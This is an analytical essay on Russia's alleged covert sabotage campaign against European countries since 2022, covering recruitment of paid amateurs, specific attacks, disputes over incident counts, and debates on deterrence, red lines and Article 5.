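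## How far has Russia's campaign against the rest of Europe gone since 2022?

Since February 2022, Russia has fought Ukraine openly but has not openly attacked any of the countries that arm Ukraine. European governments accuse Russia of attacking them covertly by paying people to burn warehouses, post incendiary parcels, blow up railway track and fly explosives into an airport. Moscow rejects the accusations.

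In the South China Sea, both sides usually film the same ships and argue about who was to blame. In Europe, people often disagree about whether Russia was involved, and sometimes about whether anything happened, which makes it much harder to judge whether restraint is weakening.

### Recruits instead of officers

After Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, European governments expelled hundreds of Russian intelligence officers who had been working under diplomatic cover, and the Russian services began hiring strangers over the internet. A study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, called this a "gig economy" approach, according to RFE/RL's *Huge Reported Spike In Russian Sabotage Operations* (2025).

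*More of the Same* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, gives the fullest account of the recruits. ICCT worked with GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank, to identify 172 people who took part in such operations. About 95 per cent were ordinary citizens with no formal connection to Russian intelligence. Nearly all did it for money, and about nine in ten worked with at least one other person.

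Recruiters usually make contact through Telegram, TikTok or a friend. Ukrainian refugees from areas Russia now occupies have heard from people they knew before the war. The first job is small and badly paid. If it goes well, later jobs are bigger and better paid, and some involve arson or explosives. RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026) quotes Kinga Redlowska, an expert on illicit finance, as saying that the money moves quickly, through cryptocurrency and informal cash services, while police cooperation across borders is slow.

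Eleven of the 172 recruits were under 18. Many others were refugees or migrants from former Soviet states, in their thirties to fifties and often in debt or out of work. Forty-four had criminal records, and handlers organised several operations from inside prisons. About half of the recruits travelled to the target country to do the job, often for a few hundred euros, and left straight afterwards.

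Only 26 of the people involved clearly supported the Kremlin. One group of these supporters, led by Dylan Earl, approached the Russian services on its own initiative and burned down a London warehouse that stored equipment for Ukraine. Some recruits did not know who was paying them. After one attempt to burn a house failed, Russian handlers posted a bounty in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived there.

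An operation in Lithuania in September 2024 shows how many people can separate an intelligence officer from an arson attempt. ICCT attributes the operation, which targeted a company that made military equipment for Ukraine, to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. A Spaniard and a man with Spanish and Colombian nationality made the first attempt. A Russian and a Belarusian travelled from Spain for the second but failed to set the equipment alight. A Cuban went to inspect the damage, and a Colombian living in Spain acted as the intermediary.

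Police who catch an arsonist can usually prove who lit the fire, but to prove who paid for it they need messages, bank records or testimony from someone higher up, who may well be in Russia. The IISS concluded in November 2026 that arrests were "highly unlikely to deter" the officers in charge, according to *Russian sabotage attacks in Europe up 16%, IISS says* (Holton, 2026).

Amateurs are also easier to catch than trained officers, so they probably make up a smaller share of the campaign than of the 172. The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026) reports that the IISS distinguishes three kinds of operative. Most are unskilled recruits, some of whom don't know what is in the packages they carry. A growing number are semi-skilled and can use more complex methods, such as home-made bombs. Russian officers handle the most important targets.

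### Parcels, a railway and an airport

In July 2024, incendiary parcels caught fire in DHL's freight network. *Russian sabotage attacks surged across Europe in 2024* (Hindustan Times, 2025) reports that Russian spies allegedly placed them at hubs in Britain, Germany and Poland. One burned at DHL's logistics centre in Leipzig and could have brought down a plane if it had ignited in the air.

This case has the strongest public evidence of the major ones, because investigators have the remains of the devices and several of the people who handled them. In August 2026, five suspects were on trial in Lithuania for terrorism. A courier in the same plot also carried tins labelled as corn but filled with explosives. Polish authorities say the GRU planned to attach them to drones for attacks, including during matches of the 2024 European football championship, but so far only the investigators' statements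 support that claim.

Three Ukrainians blew up railway track in eastern Poland in November 2025, on the line between Warsaw and the Ukrainian border. ICCT says they entered Poland for the attack and left for Belarus at once, and that a train narrowly missed the broken section. Polish investigators allege that Russian intelligence recruited them. One had reportedly worked with the Russian services for some time and taken part in a failed factory bombing in Ukraine. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said they had most likely meant to blow up the train. The suspects are beyond the reach of Polish police, so a court may never test the evidence against them. But whoever ordered the attack, anyone who blows up track on a working railway must expect that it may kill someone.

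Another incident occurred on the night of 4 August 2026 at Leipzig/Halle airport, a cargo hub that NATO and Ukraine's Antonov Airlines use for military supplies. Newsit's *Η νύχτα της 4ης Αυγούστου στη Λειψία* (2026) reconstructs the events. Just before midnight a witness reported an unknown flying object, and the airport stopped operating a few minutes later. Staff then found a drone carrying about 800 grams of explosive near parked Antonov planes. It had apparently been in the secure area for about four hours. Investigators think its operator may have controlled it through the mobile phone network, which would have hidden it from detectors that pick up ordinary drone signals. The same night, a DHL cargo plane making a second approach hit a small object, which investigators suspect was another drone. The plane was slightly damaged and landed in Hanover.

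German prosecutors began investigating an attempted explosion involving a drone at Leipzig/Halle Airport. Bluewin's *Drone Carrying Explosives at Leipzig/Halle Airport* reports that the drone had no intact detonator, which may be why the explosives didn't go off. On 1 September Germany's interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, said that the police investigation, the pattern of the attack and intelligence findings together proved Russian responsibility. This was the first time Germany had publicly blamed Moscow for a physical attack on its infrastructure, according to The Kyiv Independent's *'No longer hybrid'*. Germany then closed a Russian consulate.

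The public evidence for this attribution is weaker than for the parcels. Proto Thema's *Πώς έφτασε η Γερμανία να κατηγορεί επισήμως τη Ρωσία για το drone* notes that the German government published no specific evidence linking the drone to Moscow. The Wall Street Journal and CNN reported that anonymous American officials had also traced it to the Russian state, but those officials may have relied on the same intelligence as the Germans. The circumstantial case is fairly good, since the drone lay beside Ukrainian military transport planes at an airport where a parcel from the earlier plot had burned.

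The journalist Thomas Fazi, who doubts that Russia is waging a systematic campaign, asks why it would leave so much evidence of its role in an operation it wanted to deny. The question is reasonable, but it has two plausible answers. A drone that explodes leaves much less for investigators to examine, so the evidence may have survived only because the attack failed. Russia has also used thin disguises before, as with its unmarked soldiers in Crimea, apparently to give other governments an excuse for not acting.

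### Which drones were deliberate?

Most reports of hostile drones in Europe are more ambiguous than the Leipzig case, in which someone had brought a bomb to a chosen place. In the second week of September 2025, about twenty Russian drones crossed into Poland during a large air attack on Ukraine, and Polish and Dutch fighter jets shot some of them down. Moscow said it had not planned to strike anything in Poland. The Kyiv Independent dates the more violent phase of Russia's campaign from that incursion.

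There was no serious doubt that the drones were Russian, but it was unclear why they were in Poland. Drones can stray, especially when jamming cuts them off from satellite navigation, and Fazi (2026) notes in *The “Russian hybrid war” narrative* that both Russian and Ukrainian drones have entered NATO airspace near the border. However, twenty in one night is a lot to attribute to navigation errors. Russia may have sent some of them on purpose, or it may have planned routes close to the border without much concern for where they ended up, and nobody outside the Russian command can say with confidence which it was.

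Drones that stray from the war in Ukraine into Poland or Romania don't belong in a count of sabotage, because no one aimed them there. But each real accident makes it a little easier to pass off a deliberate attack as another accident. Tusk warned on 17 September 2026 that Russia might launch further "accidental" strikes on NATO territory to show that the allies would not defend each other.

Drones have also appeared over airports, ports and military bases hundreds of miles from Ukraine. ACLED's *Europe and Central Asia Overview* (2025) recorded about 40 suspicious sightings in November 2025, mostly in Belgium, the Netherlands and France. At 15 German international airports, sightings rose from 101 in the first half of 2025 to 166 in the first half of 2026, according to air traffic control figures cited in The Week's *Leipzig drone explosives* (2026). But a reported sighting may be a hobbyist's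 drone or not a drone at all, and people report more sightings once drones are in the news.

*Russia's UAV Campaign Over Europe*, an IISS study (Edwards, Fox O'Loughlin and Bearn, 2026), makes the most thorough case that Russia was involved in drone flights over Europe. It covers drones that appeared over airports, military bases, ports, energy facilities, arms companies and nuclear sites between August 2024 and February 2026. In September 2025, French authorities seized the Boracay, a tanker from the shadow fleet (ageing ships that carry Russian oil to evade sanctions), on suspicion of involvement in drone flights over Denmark. The IISS does not claim that every sighting was Russian, according to Il Foglio's *Putin's unconventional war against Europe* (2026), and the overall pattern is more convincing than most of the individual sightings.

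### What the counts count

ICCT and GLOBSEC list 151 attacks and plots between February 2022 and February 2026, or about three a month. The list includes foiled plots, such as a plan to burn down a Ukrainian courier company's building in Bucharest.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counted far fewer acts, 50 since 2022, according to a summary by 112.ua. Its definition is not especially narrow, since CSIS's *Russia's Shadow War Against the West* includes ships' anchors dragged across cables, electronic attacks and the use of illegal migrants as a weapon, as well as explosives and fires.

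| Count | Result | What goes in |
|---|---|---|
| German authorities, cited by ICCT | 320 in 2025 | Suspected sabotage attempts in Germany, whose perpetrators are rarely known |
| CSIS | 50 from 2022 into 2025 | Sabotage and attempted sabotage, including electronic attack and the use of migrants |
| IISS, 2025 | More than 30 in 2024 | Suspected sabotage, from GPS interference to assassination plots |
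| IISS, 2026 | About 90 in the year to September 2026, after about 100 the year before | A wider range of hostile activity, of which sabotage is one part |
| ICCT and GLOBSEC | 151 from February 2022 to February 2026 | Attacks and plots, including graffiti and posters |

The total number of incidents recorded by the IISS fell by about a tenth in the year to September 2026. Press reports do not include the totals, but The Insider's figures are enough to estimate them. Fourteen arson attacks made up 16 per cent of all incidents that year, and seven made up 7 per cent the year before. UA.News' *Russia-attributed sabotage incidents in Europe rise 16%* (2026) confirms that recorded activity declined overall. The widely reported rise of 16 per cent refers to sabotage alone, and the Wall Street Journal put it at 14 per cent in its report on the same study.

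The Associated Press maps incidents that Western officials have blamed on Russia or its allies, so its map reflects what governments have said in public. For its 2025 count, the IISS drew on its own monitoring, ACLED's data and a Leiden University dataset by the terrorism researcher Bart Schuurman. The IISS and Leiden figures therefore aren't independent checks on each other.

Police often say nothing until an investigation ends, so some incidents are counted late. ICCT added 41 incidents to its list in February 2026, and 29 of them had happened before the summer of 2025. The apparent lull in the first half of 2025 was therefore probably real but smaller than it looked at the time. CSIS found only four incidents in that period, according to Small Wars Journal (2025), but ICCT later added eight from early 2025. The IISS's newer count includes 55 incidents between November 2024 and March 2025,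 more than its earlier study found in all of 2024.

Reports of the campaign also contain errors. ICCT's *In the Media* (2025) relays a Politico report of more than 110 acts of sabotage between January and July. The later update implies that 110 was the total from February 2022 to the summer of 2025. The error makes the rate of sabotage look about six times as high as the researchers found.

The IISS also finds that incidents come in waves, with 61 between September and December 2025 and 25 in August and September 2026. Its analysts see this as a possible sign of central planning, and according to UA.News' *Europe is under threat from Russian sabotage operations* (2026), they also found signs that one network coordinated attacks in several countries. The waves alone are weak evidence of central planning, because one arrest can expose several old incidents at once and a scare about drones can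 produce weeks of reports.

### The sceptics' case

Fazi criticizes these totals in Responsible Statecraft's *Evidence of a Russian 'hybrid war' in Europe is vanishingly thin* (2026). He writes that reports count anywhere from 52 to 255 Russian hybrid attacks since February 2022, a wide range for what is meant to be a single campaign, and he blames the lack of an agreed definition. Some lists contain only physical sabotage, while others include pro-Kremlin stickers, peace demonstrations and Russian navy ships passing through the English Channel.

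Counts of Russian operations differ partly because organisations include different things. ICCT counts the pigs' heads that a group of Serbians left outside mosques around Paris, and it highlights a man sticking pro-Russian posters on the Arc de Triomphe alongside the Polish railway bombing. S&P Global (2025), a financial data company, defines sabotage so broadly that it includes cyberattacks and information operations. Some of the difference comes from lists that stop at different dates. For both reasons, one organisation's figure for 2024 isn't comparable with another's for 2026.

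Fazi also complains that the evidence against Russia usually consists of news reports in which Western officials say they suspect it, and that this is enough to put an incident on a list. He cites the reaction to Leipzig. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called the evidence clear on the day of Berlin's announcement, although Germany had published none. That same month, a Spanish newspaper reported a CIA warning about Russian drone attacks from ships in the Mediterranean. Within a day, France's president and Italy's defence minister denied receiving any such warning.

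The Nord Stream case is probably the best example of a hasty suspicion. According to ACLED's *Testing the waters* (2025), European officials suspected Russia after explosions wrecked the gas pipelines in September 2022, and signs of a Ukrainian operation emerged only a year later. Anyone counting Russian attacks in late 2022 might have wrongly included the largest act of sabotage in Europe.

The lists are more selective than he suggests. According to Hindustan Times, the IISS gave each incident in its 2025 dataset a confidence level and left out fires in Lithuania and Latvia, and at arms plants in Wales and Germany, because it found no credible link to Russia. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, while ICCT attributes only 15 incidents in Germany to Russia over four years.

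Fazi also names four well-known cases in which, he says, Russian involvement was "ultimately ruled out". Two hold up well. He reports that the plane carrying the European Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, never lost the GPS signal that Russia had supposedly jammed. Investigators traced the 2025 fire that closed Heathrow Airport to a fault in an electrical substation. He also seems to be right about the third, a DHL cargo plane that crashed in Lithuania in November 2024. But that crash has no bearing on the DHL parcel fires four months earlier, which led to criminal charges.

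The fourth case, the damage to cables in the Baltic Sea in late 2024, doesn't support his claim. He attributes it to Chinese and Hong Kong ships dragging their anchors. For the Chinese ship, he links to a Deutsche Welle report that Sweden found no proof of intent, which doesn't rule intent out. The Hong Kong ship damaged a gas pipeline in October 2023, about a year earlier. In another incident, on Christmas Day 2024, a tanker carrying Russian oil cut a power cable between Finland and Estonia. A Finnish court dismissed the case against the tanker's officers for lack of jurisdiction, without settling what they had intended.

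Anchors do sometimes drag by accident, so these cases should be listed as unresolved. But Fazi's headline goes too far. A British court convicted three men over the London warehouse fire, which prosecutors said Russian mercenaries had organised. Police also hold the parcels, the explosive tins and the Romanian bombs, which remain evidence even if some accusations against Russia were false.

He also suggests that the talk of hybrid war may itself be psychological warfare by NATO and EU governments against their own citizens. His evidence is that leaders reacted quickly and said similar things. But sincerely alarmed allied governments would have done the same, so this inference is much weaker than the ones he criticises.

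### More explosives, and no deaths so far

Attacks clearly became more frequent at first. Between 2023 and 2024, incidents nearly tripled in CSIS's count and almost quadrupled in the IISS's. The trend after 2024 is less clear. Both think tanks found a drop in the first half of 2025, and in the year to September 2026 the IISS recorded somewhat more sabotage but fewer incidents overall.

Severity has changed more. The IISS recorded seven arson attacks and four incidents with explosives in the year to September 2025, then 14 arson attacks and 11 incidents with explosives in the following year. The total rose from 11 to 25. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a split this uneven would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. The real probability is somewhat higher because a single network can set several fires, but the increase is unlikely to be noise. Some of the newer bombs have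 timers or remote detonators.

According to Fakti.bg's *WSJ* (2026), the IISS has recorded no casualties in the operations it reviewed. Those operations can't include every killing in which people suspect Russia. In February 2024, gunmen in Spain shot dead Maksim Kuzminov, a Russian pilot who had defected to Ukraine. No one has proved who ordered it, and Moscow was pursuing defectors in Europe long before 2022, so his death is weak evidence about whether Russia has become more willing to kill other Europeans.

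Luck appears to be a large part of why no one died. At Leipzig the drone failed to explode, and in Poland a train missed the broken track. In October 2025, Romanian officials defused incendiary devices at a Ukrainian courier company's office in Bucharest and said the plot had endangered a very large number of lives, according to Hindustan Times' *Russia Escalates Attacks on Europe*. These plots show that the perpetrators were at least willing to risk killing many people. Only the railway attack strongly suggests that they intended to kill, because a bomb on the line is a poor way to send a warning without endangering passengers.

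The targets suggest that the campaign has grown but remains restrained. In the latest year of IISS data, more than half of the incidents were attacks on the arms industry, transport or energy, and more than half took place in Poland and Germany, which make and move much of Ukraine's aid. 112.ua reports that CSIS found no attacks in Serbia or Hungary, whose governments were friendlier to Moscow. But new kinds of target that matter to Ukraine's war effort keep appearing. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian sabotage attacks across Europe fall short of strategic goals* (2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026, arsonists in Poland, Bulgaria and Lithuania attacked infrastructure for Starlink, the satellite internet network that Ukraine's army relies on. Investigators from four countries plan a joint inquiry, and a link to Russia remains unproven.

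Many acts go unanswered, mostly because nobody can say for certain who was responsible. Anastasia Pociumban of the German Council on Foreign Relations told The Kyiv Independent that governments often use the delay in establishing responsibility to avoid costly responses and prevent panic. Arrests have increased, and several countries have expelled Russian officers or closed consulates. The IISS found no clear evidence that these measures had made sabotage less attractive to the Kremlin. Sabotage has achieved little for the Kremlin, though, since military aid to Ukraine has continued and European defence spending rose by about 12 per cent in both 2024 and 2025.

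Russian uniformed forces have not openly attacked a NATO country, although a Russian warship has fired flares at a Danish military helicopter. Seth Jones, who led the CSIS study, thinks Moscow deliberately limited the violence to avoid increasing support for Ukraine. The IISS suggested in 2025 that Russian intelligence might have pulled back after the DHL parcels because it had come too close to a crisis with NATO. If so, fear of the response restrained it only briefly, because the bombs in Bucharest and on the Polish railway followed within 18 months of the parcels.

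Russia also has less control over its campaign than China does. The captain of a Chinese cutter can turn off the water cannon when a boat gets too close, but an officer in Moscow who has paid a stranger to carry an explosive parcel can do little once it is in the post, and the stranger may not know what is in it. The IISS warns that a mass-casualty incident is possible and could lead to demands for retaliation and divide European governments. Such an incident could happen without anyone in the Kremlin having decided to kill, if a recruit placed a device badly or a timer ran fast.

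## What happens when a defender names a line or hits back?

If a recruit's bomb killed a hundred people on a European train, governments would have a few days to decide whether Russia had attacked them. They could prepare by saying what they would not tolerate. The Philippines did this in 2024, when its president named the killing of a Filipino as a limit. NATO says it has a limit but won't say what it is. Other governments have pushed back without declaring a limit, and some soon retreated.

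### The killing of a Filipino

On 31 May 2024, President Marcos took questions at the Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference in Singapore. He said that a wilful act that killed a Filipino would come very close to what the Philippines defines as an act of war, and that his government would respond accordingly. He said he believed the United States held the same standard.

In their 1951 mutual defense treaty, the United States and the Philippines each declare that they would act against an "armed attack" on the other in the Pacific area, following their own constitutional procedures. For decades American officials left it unclear whether this covered the South China Sea. In 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said it covered attacks there on Philippine forces, aircraft and public vessels. In May 2023 the two governments confirmed in joint guidelines that this included their coast guards.

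Marcos's line depends on the result of an act, while the American line depends on the kind of act. If a Chinese cutter deliberately ran down a fishing boat and drowned the crew, it would cross his line but not obviously the American one, because a fishing boat isn't a public vessel. A shell fired through the empty bow of a Philippine coast guard ship would cross the American line but not his. Neither line is fully clear. Anyone can verify a death, but whether it was "wilful" is a judgement about intent, and China would dispute it. The same jet of water may also break a windscreen in one case and kill someone in another.

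The boarding at Second Thomas Shoal, in which a Philippine soldier lost his thumb, came seventeen days after Marcos spoke. Four days later his executive secretary, Lucas Bersamin, said that Manila was not ready to classify it as an armed attack and that it was probably a misunderstanding or an accident. The defence secretary, Gilberto Teodoro, then contradicted him and called it a deliberate and illegal use of force. Marcos settled on the view that the Chinese had acted deliberately but had not made an armed attack. Washington condemned China's conduct and repeated what the treaty covers, without saying that it covered this incident.

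That choice probably helped calm things, since the two sides reached their understanding on resupply within weeks. If Manila had invoked the treaty, Washington would have had to use force or visibly decline to. But Beijing also learned that men with knives and axes can board a Philippine navy boat without committing an "armed attack". Chinese crews have since used water cannon, hulls and a baton, and nobody has died. This is what one would expect if the line deterred killing but permitted lesser violence. Marcos's statement can explain only a little of this pattern, though, because Chinese crews had avoided killing Filipinos for years before he spoke.

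Manila has usually responded to lesser acts by publicizing them. Its coast guard began releasing footage systematically in early 2023, after a Chinese ship pointed a laser at one of its crews, and it often takes journalists along. The footage makes attribution easy and has helped Manila win support abroad. China has responded by publishing its own videos, so the two sides now argue about who started it rather than what happened. Marcos has ruled out arming Philippine ships with water cannon to fire back.

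In September 2023 Manila also sent a diver to cut the anchor rope of a floating barrier that China had strung across the entrance to Scarborough Shoal. China removed the rest of the barrier and did not retaliate with force. Cutting the rope carried little risk, but it changed little, because China put out new barriers in later months.

### Article 5 without a threshold

Article 5 of NATO's treaty commits every member to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, and to take whatever action it considers necessary. The allies have invoked it once, after the attacks of September 2001. In 2016 they agreed that a hybrid attack could trigger it too. The Kyiv Independent notes that they didn't define what an attacker would have to do and left that to individual states. The position hasn't changed. In London Loves Business' *NATO issues stark warning to Putin*, an unnamed senior NATO official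 calls it an "explicit policy" that hybrid attacks can reach the level of Article 5.

Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, defends the lack of a clear threshold as part of deterrence. Fakti.bg's *Rutte* quotes him as promising in September 2026 that the alliance would never say exactly what triggers Article 5. On 2 December he told reporters that the allies are always "a little bit ambiguous" because they don't want Russia to be too clear about it, but that he was pretty sure the Russians knew where the red lines were (Anews' *NATO chief says Russia knows alliances red lines on Article 5* (2026)). These claims are hard to reconcile, because the ambiguity hides nothing from Russia if it knows where the line is, and otherwise Russia may cross it by mistake. Perhaps Rutte meant that Russia knows a tank column would cross the line but has to guess about other actions.

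Silence about its line helps a defender only if the rival guesses too low. Suppose we could rank hostile acts from 1 to 10, and a defender would retaliate with force against anything from 6 upwards. If it announces this and the rival believes it, the rival can safely do anything up to 5. If it stays silent and the rival thinks the line is at 4, the rival stops at 3, which is better for the defender. But a rival that thinks the line is at 8 will go to 7 and cause a clash that neither side wanted. Silence therefore suits a defender with a fierce reputation. A defender whose rival thinks it timid should announce its line, although that rival is also less likely to believe it.

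NATO may not have a secret threshold. Julian Pawlak, a security expert at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, doubts whether European politicians know where their line is. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, has said his country would not be drawn into a war "because of some Article 5". Some members may hesitate to invoke the article for fear that a feeble response from the others would damage it. Donald Tusk thinks Moscow wants to show that the response would be feeble.

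In November 2026 three Russian cruise missiles fell in south-eastern Poland, about 35 kilometres from an area where European armies were exercising. Warsaw asked its allies to consider shooting down missiles and drones over Ukraine when they are heading for NATO airspace. Rutte said there was no consensus for that, and NATO sent a surveillance aircraft, according to Fakti.bg. Moscow can learn a good deal about an undeclared line from decisions like this, even if NATO publishes little.

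### Two retreats and a new boldness

In June 2022 Lithuania stopped trains from carrying goods under EU sanctions across its territory to Kaliningrad, a piece of Russia cut off from the rest by Lithuania and Poland. Russia threatened to retaliate, which alarmed Brussels, and Brussels pressed Lithuania to relent. Russia had not acted on its threat when the European Commission declared in July that such goods could go by rail after all.

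In May 2025 Estonia's navy tried to stop a tanker from Russia's shadow fleet. A Russian Su-35 fighter flew into NATO airspace to shield the ship, and the Estonians did not board it. Estonia later said it would refrain from detaining such ships because of the risk of a military response. In the terms Altman used for the Berlin blockade, the fighter left Estonia to choose between firing first and giving way.

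Both retreats were bad for deterrence, because Moscow saw that a threat or a single flight was enough to make a country back down, but they were reasonable decisions for small countries next to Russia. Edward Lucas, a British journalist who heads the Baltic International Security Center, would spread the risk by having another country respond. If a Russian drone violated Estonian airspace, then Sweden, Germany or Britain might hit back. France, a large nuclear power, seized the Boracay in the Atlantic four months after Estonia failed to do the same in the Gulf of Finland, which suggests that he has a point.

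Since then, European governments have become more willing to use force against unmanned craft and to board unescorted ships. The Kyiv Independent reports that allies are less fearful about shooting down drones and that navies are detaining suspected shadow-fleet vessels. None of this has led to a Russian attack on a NATO country, but Romania's former defence minister, Radu Miruță, said that his country had been on the edge of a direct clash with Russia in August 2026, after its air force neutralised an explosive sea drone near a gas platform in the Black Sea, according to OBOZ.UA's *Гібридні атаки Росії можуть призвести до застосування Статті 5 НАТО*.

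So far, Russia has answered firmness with threats, displays and reprisals of about the same size. This record does not show that pushing back is safe, because governments mostly push back when they expect no serious consequences and leave alone the cases that might have gone badly.

Germany's response to Leipzig is the clearest example of such an exchange. On 1 September it announced it would close Russia's last consulate in the country, in Bonn, and the Russian House, a cultural centre in Berlin. It also tightened visa rules for Russians, and said it would propose more names for EU sanctions and press harder on the shadow fleet (The Brussels Times' *Berlin takes retaliatory action against Moscow*). The Russian embassy said more than 150 staff and relatives would have to leave (Hürriyet Daily News' *Germany, Russia order consulate closures in sabotage dispute*). Putin called the measures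 a grave mistake. Six days later Russia ordered Germany to close its consulate in St Petersburg and confirmed it was shutting Germany's Goethe-Institut cultural centres (Los Angeles Times' *Russia shuts German consulate in St. Petersburg after drone incident* (2026)).

Closing consulates is a limited punishment because the other side can retaliate in kind within a week. Berlin was reportedly also preparing to give Ukraine more air defences and intelligence support (Kyiv Independent's *Russia to close German consulate in St. Petersburg*), a less visible step but probably a heavier punishment. Russia has no equivalent way to hurt Germany, and the help goes to Ukraine, which the sabotage was meant to deprive of it.

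Denmark and Russia have had a similar exchange. In late November 2026 Copenhagen expelled a Russian diplomat after accusing Russia's intelligence services of plotting to kill an American Ukrainian citizen in Denmark. On 1 December Moscow ordered Denmark's defence attaché to leave.

The same day, Estonia closed all five crossings on its border with Russia in response to an arson attack in August and an attempted attack in November on companies that make military equipment for Ukraine. Its interior minister, Igor Taro, said the aim was to make Estonia and Europe "an unfriendly operational environment" for Russian intelligence. The Russian foreign ministry called the closure an "anti-Russian stunt". It most directly hurts people in Narva, the Estonian town across the river from Russia. Alla Aliyeva told reporters that she was giving up her job at a local school because her husband and her 85-year-old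 mother live on the other side (Los Angeles Times' *Estonia closes its border with Russia after officials blame Moscow for sabotage* (2026)). The closure will make it harder for handlers to move people and money by road, but it does nothing to stop recruits who live in Estonia or arrive from elsewhere in the EU, as the arsonists sent from Spain to Lithuania did.

### A price list or a surprise

Pawlak wants Europe to tell Moscow in advance how it will respond to specific actions, for example by sending another shipment of arms to Ukraine. He sees a "deterrence gap" between the measures Europe now takes and a full military response, and he thinks slow, weak reactions encourage Russia to see how far it can go. Linas Kojala, who runs a security think tank in Lithuania, makes a similar case in a New York Times analysis, as summarised by the Romanian broadcaster Digi24. He would tie every attack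 to a definite response and give governments the money and legal authority beforehand, so that they don't have to start a new debate after each incident.

Lucas would rather "blindside" the Kremlin. A single act of sabotage might lead to a money-laundering investigation in one country, the impounding of an unseaworthy ship in another and a cyberattack launched from a third. Russia would be unable to prepare for the response or decide beforehand that it could bear it.

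Surprise addresses the main flaw in Pawlak's plan, which is that publishing a response lets the attacker decide in advance whether an attack is worth it. If burning a warehouse leads to one more arms shipment, which Ukraine would probably have received anyway, the Kremlin may find that acceptable. Any list also has gaps, and challengers look for them. Finally, an "if A, then B" policy requires proof of who did A. Germany took four weeks to blame Russia for the Leipzig drone, although it had the drone.

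But surprise makes it harder to teach a rule. Schelling thought that enemies who can't negotiate need rules simple enough to recognise in each other's conduct. If a tanker were impounded in one port and a server went down somewhere else, officers in Moscow might not see either as a response to a fire in Tallinn. They might take the cyberattack for a new attack and answer it. Lucas recognises another danger, that a European country might escalate and then back down again when Russia threatens it. He calls that prospect "disastrous", and it is roughly what happened over Kaliningrad.

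The two men disagree less than they seem to. Pawlak wants to settle in advance both whether a response will come and what it will be. Lucas wants the Kremlin to be certain of a response but unsure what form it will take. NATO leaves both questions open. Rutte adds that some responses are invisible and that they won't always be tit for tat. That may be wise, but a response that Moscow can't see, or can't trace to its own act, deters nothing. Of the three positions, NATO's seems the weakest below the level of Article 5. Governments could combine the other two by publishing a minimum response, such as a fixed addition to Ukraine's air defences after any attack they can prove, and keeping any further measures secret.

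Camille Grand, a former senior NATO official whom Digi24 also cites, would first stay calm and avoid letting Moscow provoke a disproportionate response, though he thinks caution mustn't turn into passivity. An automatic response would make such provocation easier, especially if a third party could fake an attack.

In *Putin Has No Red Lines*, Nigel Gould-Davies, a former British ambassador to Belarus, rejects the language of red lines. He was writing early in the full-scale war, mainly about the fear that helping Ukraine might cross a Russian line and set off a nuclear attack. He finds three flaws in thinking about red lines. People treat the lines as fixed, but governments change their minds about what they can accept. People also think about the escalation that would follow and forget that it would be risky for the state that escalates. And a state that knows its rival respects red lines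 will claim more of them than it has.

His examples of the first flaw are American. In 2012 President Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line, but his response was muted when a sarin attack killed hundreds of civilians a year later. The West fought for twenty years to keep the Taliban out of Kabul, then accepted their return in 2021. In Russia's case, Ukrainian troops retook Kherson six weeks after Putin declared it part of Russia, and no nuclear strike followed.

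Obama's red line did not prevent Syria from using chemical weapons, but his threat of air strikes afterwards led Syria to give up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemical agents under a deal with Russia. This punishment only partly succeeded, because the Syrian government kept or rebuilt some of its chemical agents and used sarin again in 2017.

Gould-Davies argues persuasively against red lines for conduct that varies by degrees. But he still wants one of the few clear ones, since he says the West should communicate the certainty of severe consequences if Russia uses a nuclear weapon. His argument works best as a warning to defenders not to believe every limit that an aggressor announces. He would have them ask instead what options the rival has at each moment and how to make the better ones more attractive. For the Estonian navy in May 2025, the useful question was what Russia would do if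 the navy boarded the tanker, and whether Moscow could bear the consequences of shooting at an Estonian ship. Estonia could not be sure of the answer, and its own crew was at risk.

### Troops who stand in the way

A tripwire force is a small body of troops that couldn't hold a place against a serious attack but whose deaths would draw their country into the fight. Altman thinks tripwires are often the best tool against faits accomplis, but he calls a clear declaratory policy "no panacea". In his story of the wallet, the thief can grab it without shooting anyone. Soldiers on a reef or at a border post remove that option. His precedent is West Berlin, where the Western garrisons never had to fight the Soviet army, though they would have lost.

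He also cautions that sending the troops can itself be a provocation, or even a fait accompli. An ally's soldiers may not be enough to deter the aggressor, and sending American soldiers may not be worth the risk and cost to the United States. He considers the lack of Japanese troops on the Senkakus, uninhabited islands that Japan controls and China claims, a serious vulnerability, but he warns that the chance to put them there safely is shrinking as China grows stronger. He suggests that if China seized only the largest island, Japan might occupy the smaller ones still empty rather than choose between fighting and protesting.

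The marines on the Sierra Madre are in effect a tripwire. China has not landed on Second Thomas Shoal, but it has targeted the boats that carry the marines' food, much as Stalin blocked the roads to Berlin. At Sabina Shoal, the Teresa Magbanua, a coast guard ship doing a similar job, had to leave because Manila couldn't keep it supplied. A tripwire therefore protects a place from seizure but makes its supply line the next target. It also works only while the troops are there. Altman warns that China could take positions in the Spratlys without firing a shot during a storm, when the garrisons had left for safety.

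A new tripwire is more likely to provoke escalation than one already in place. The marines already at Second Thomas Shoal don't force Beijing to decide anything today. If Manila tried to land marines at Scarborough Shoal, Chinese cutters would have to stop them or lose control of the shoal, and either side might shoot first. Maass prefers allied forces that make a real contribution to local defence. They are harder to brush aside, but a larger force is easier for the rival to describe as a threat.

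Against sabotage a tripwire is no use, because a paid recruit with a can of petrol isn't trying to take territory.

### Guards, police and fences

On 14 November 2026 a group tried to break into Threod Systems, an Estonian drone manufacturer near Tallinn, to cause an explosion and start a fire. The company's guards stopped them before they did much damage, and police detained eight people, according to *NATO member Estonia to shut Russia border after 'sabotage attack'* (Silverman, 2026). Estonia's security service said the GRU had commissioned the attack. In August, arsonists had attacked another Estonian defence company, Milrem Robotics.

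This is the simplest form of deterrence by denial. It doesn't require a credible threat or proof of who sent the attackers. European governments are spending heavily to protect airports, railway junctions and factories. Estonia plans to let its own and allied soldiers do more police work so it can deal with unmarked troops like those in Crimea.

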